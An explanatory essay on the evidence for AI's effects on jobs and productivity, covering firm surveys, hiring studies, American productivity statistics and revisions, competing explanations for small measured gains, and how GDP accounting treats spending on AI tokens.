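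Managers' recent forecasts about AI have been poor, at least for jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. When McKinsey asked again in 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The result was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in respondents doesn't explain the gap. Still, the share expecting cuts over the following year rose to 39%.

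An average can also hide large gains at a few firms. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found substantial differences between firms. That fits the spending data, in which a small minority of firms buys most of the AI.

Executives are more positive when they talk to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on earnings calls, though AI's effects aren't clear in national data. Chief executives on these calls want the share price to rise, so their answers to anonymous surveys are probably more candid.

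### Jobs after a company adopts AI

Ramp's economists linked the company's payment records to workforce records from Revelio Labs. Kharazian (2026) reports in *Does AI eliminate jobs?* that in a sample of more than 21,000 American firms, those that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over the next two years. Entry-level headcount grew by 12% at the firms that spent the most on AI.

All of the growth came from the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in their first three months, which took only about $30 per employee per month. Headcount at these firms started to rise six to twelve months after adoption, while headcount at the others didn't change significantly. Kharazian attributes the growth to AI making it cheaper to build software and run an office, so a firm can take on work it couldn't afford before and hire people to do it.

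It is at least as likely that growing firms buy more AI as that AI makes firms grow. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, had more engineers, and were more likely to have venture capital. A firm's AI use was more closely related to who had funded it than to its industry. A start-up might raise $20 million, buy AI tools for all 100 employees in the first month, and then spend a year recruiting. Its records would show heavy AI spending followed by growth, even if the tools did not contribute to that growth.

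Grouping firms by how much they spent makes this problem worse, because a firm that plans to expand has a reason to spend more from the start. The amounts also look too small to explain so much hiring. At $30 per employee per month, a firm with 100 employees pays $36,000 a year for AI, while ten more employees at $100,000 each cost $1 million. AI might bring in enough new business to pay for them, but new funding is a simpler explanation for at least part of the growth. A better comparison would match each heavy spender with a firm that had been growing as fast and raised money at the same time.

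Chen and Stratton, who studied how code review holds back software output, found no change in firms' total employment from coding agents, and their data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only falls larger than 13.8%.

These results don't rule out large cuts to engineering teams. If engineers are 20% of a firm's staff, cutting 13.8% of them reduces total employment by just under 2.8%, which is within both limits. Chen and Stratton also counted total employment from LinkedIn profiles, which people who lose a job may be slow to update. Their study is good evidence that agents hadn't caused mass layoffs across these firms by March 2026, but not that engineers' jobs were safe.

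The Ramp study and Chen and Stratton's study don't necessarily conflict. Ramp followed firms for two years after they first paid for any AI, while few firms in Chen and Stratton's study could have had agents for much more than a year.

Job counts alone can't show whether productivity has risen, because the same change in jobs can go with very different changes in output:

| Invented firm | Output | Jobs | Output per employee |
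|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps it win new customers | +25% | +10% | +14% |
| It grows in the same way as before | +10% | +10% | 0% |
| AI replaces some of its staff | 0% | −10% | +11% |
| It loses customers and cuts staff | −10% | −10% | 0% |

Productivity rises in the first and third firms, but one is hiring and the other is cutting jobs.

### The latest American figures

Labour productivity, or output per hour, in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose by about 0.9% in those three months, which would add up to about 3.6% if it continued for a year. Productivity rose 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

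The yearly figure is better to quote because quarterly growth rates vary widely. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.6% in the fourth and 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Changes in AI use could not explain such swings.

Revisions can be large too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% but had raised the figure to 2.1% by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). In March 2026 it lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Partly because of that, its estimate of yearly productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

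The recent rise in productivity growth is weak evidence of an effect from AI, though some people take it as a sign of one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives average growth of 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But 2.1% is also the average since 1947, and the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth also slowed while agents spread, which doesn't suggest that they had a large effect. For all businesses, including farms, productivity grew 3.0% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to mid-2026.

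The Bureau lists many other influences on output per hour, including investment, how fully companies use their capacity, how they organise work, and the skill and effort of their staff. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, try to isolate AI's effect. They conclude that its effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup is probably due to causes that came before generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

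Their conclusion fits the timing, but they did most of the analysis in June 2026, and agents have improved and spread since. A small effect on the whole economy is also compatible with large effects in a few firms. If firms that produce 5% of national output became 10% more productive, the national figure would rise by only 0.5%.

### Two explanations for the small effect

Some economists think the gains are real but delayed. When a company adopts a technology that changes how people work, it has to train staff, redesign jobs and drop old procedures. National statisticians don't count most of this effort as output, so measured productivity first dips and later rises steeply. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that including the uncounted investment that went with computers and software would have put American total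 factor productivity about 16% above its official level by the end of 2017.

An invented company of 100 people shows the arithmetic. It takes ten people off customer work for two years to reorganise around AI.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People serving customers | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| People reorganising the work | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sales per person serving customers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 | $230,000 |
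| Total sales | $20.0m | $18.0m | $18.9m | $23.0m |
| Measured growth in output per employee | | −10% | +5% | +22% |
| Growth if reorganising counts as output | | 0% | +5% | +10% |

The last row values the reorganisers' work at $200,000 a person. By year 3 the company is 15% more productive by either measure, but the official measure is too low in year 1 and too high in year 3. If companies across the whole economy moved 1% of working hours into reorganisation over two years, measured growth would be about half a percentage point lower each year.

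Other economists think that the gains are small because AI helps with too little of the economy's work. Daron Acemoglu published the best-known calculation in 2024, a forecast for the following ten years:

1. AI could do or help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value.
2. It would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. It would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so total costs there would fall by about 14.4%.
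4. The gain in total factor productivity is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over the decade.

The 27% is the average of two gains measured in 2023, 40% in the writing experiment and 14% in customer support. Current models can do far more, so all three inputs are probably too low now. Doubling each input multiplies the result by eight, to about 5.3% over ten years, or half a percent a year. The method also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than doing existing work at lower cost.

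National figures can't settle whether coding tools work, because the effect on them would be too small. If software development is 2% of the economy and agents raise the amount of finished software by 12%, the most that Chen and Stratton's data allow, national output would rise by 0.24%. Spread over two years, that is 0.12 points a year, less than the 0.2 points by which the Bureau's estimate for the years since 2019 changed in a single release.

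The J-curve is harder to test because it predicts weak results today, so a company could use it to excuse any amount of spending. Testing it requires a date by which the gains should appear, or a comparison of whether firms that reorganised early pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. McKinsey's figures provide limited evidence of such a difference. Nearly three-quarters of respondents who reported large profit effects said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the first group had only 92 people, and profitable companies can more easily afford to reorganise.

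Both explanations fit the figures so far. Adding up AI's effects on individual tasks gives the better estimate of what it has already contributed, because that contribution depends mostly on how much work AI has been used for. Neither approach can forecast the next few years with much confidence, because plausible inputs change the result eightfold.

### How GDP records AI spending

The output in the productivity figure comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. To avoid double counting, statisticians subtract what each company buys from others and uses up. If an online shop pays Anthropic $100 for tokens to answer customers' emails, Anthropic's contribution to GDP rises by up to $100 and the shop's falls by $100, unless the shop sells more. The purchase by itself adds nothing to GDP. A consumer's subscription does add to GDP, because the consumer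 is the final buyer, and so do sales to customers abroad.

Statisticians count software that a company will use for more than a year as investment, like a machine, and investment is part of GDP. This applies to software a company writes for itself as well as software it buys.

Software that a company writes for its own use has no sale price, so statisticians value it by what it cost to make, mainly the developers' pay and the goods and services they used. Tokens are one of those services. Here is the same stock-control program, written by the online shop in three ways:

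| | No AI | AI adds cost but saves no time | AI halves the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' hours | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Pay at $100 an hour | $500,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Tokens | $0 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Other inputs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Value of the program at cost | $600,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Recorded value per developer hour | $120 | $160 | $160 |
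| Programs per 10,000 developer hours | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the second column, the shop wastes $200,000 on tokens, and its recorded output rises by the same amount. Recorded value per developer hour rises by a third, although the developers do the same work and produce the same program. In the third column, the developers really are twice as productive, but recorded value per hour also rises by a third. Valuing the program at cost therefore shows the same gain per hour for waste as for a real doubling of productivity.

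Adjusting for inflation doesn't solve this. Statisticians remove changes in token prices, but the shop in the second column pays more because it uses more tokens.

The actual national accounts are less sensitive than the table. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, doesn't have data on each company's token bill. It estimates the value of software that companies write for their own use largely from the number and pay of programmers, with an allowance for other costs. Until that allowance catches up with AI spending, the accounts will leave out much of the token cost, and a company that needs fewer programmers will seem to be investing less in software.

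The distortion is probably still small. If American companies used $30 billion of tokens a year to write software for their own use, and statisticians counted all of it, GDP of roughly $30 trillion would be about 0.1% higher. This one-off rise would be larger than the 0.07% a year in Acemoglu's forecast, so it could confuse anyone looking for an effect of that size.

Measured output can also fall when companies use coding agents well. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with agents. If a company builds a program for $50,000 instead of paying $300,000 for a long-term licence to an equivalent one, recorded investment is $250,000 lower. The saving shows up in GDP only when someone spends the $250,000 on something else.

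Carollo and colleagues find that companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, which is its total sales before subtracting what it buys from others. Growth in that part largely reflects AI spending, so it would be circular to use it as evidence that the spending pays off.
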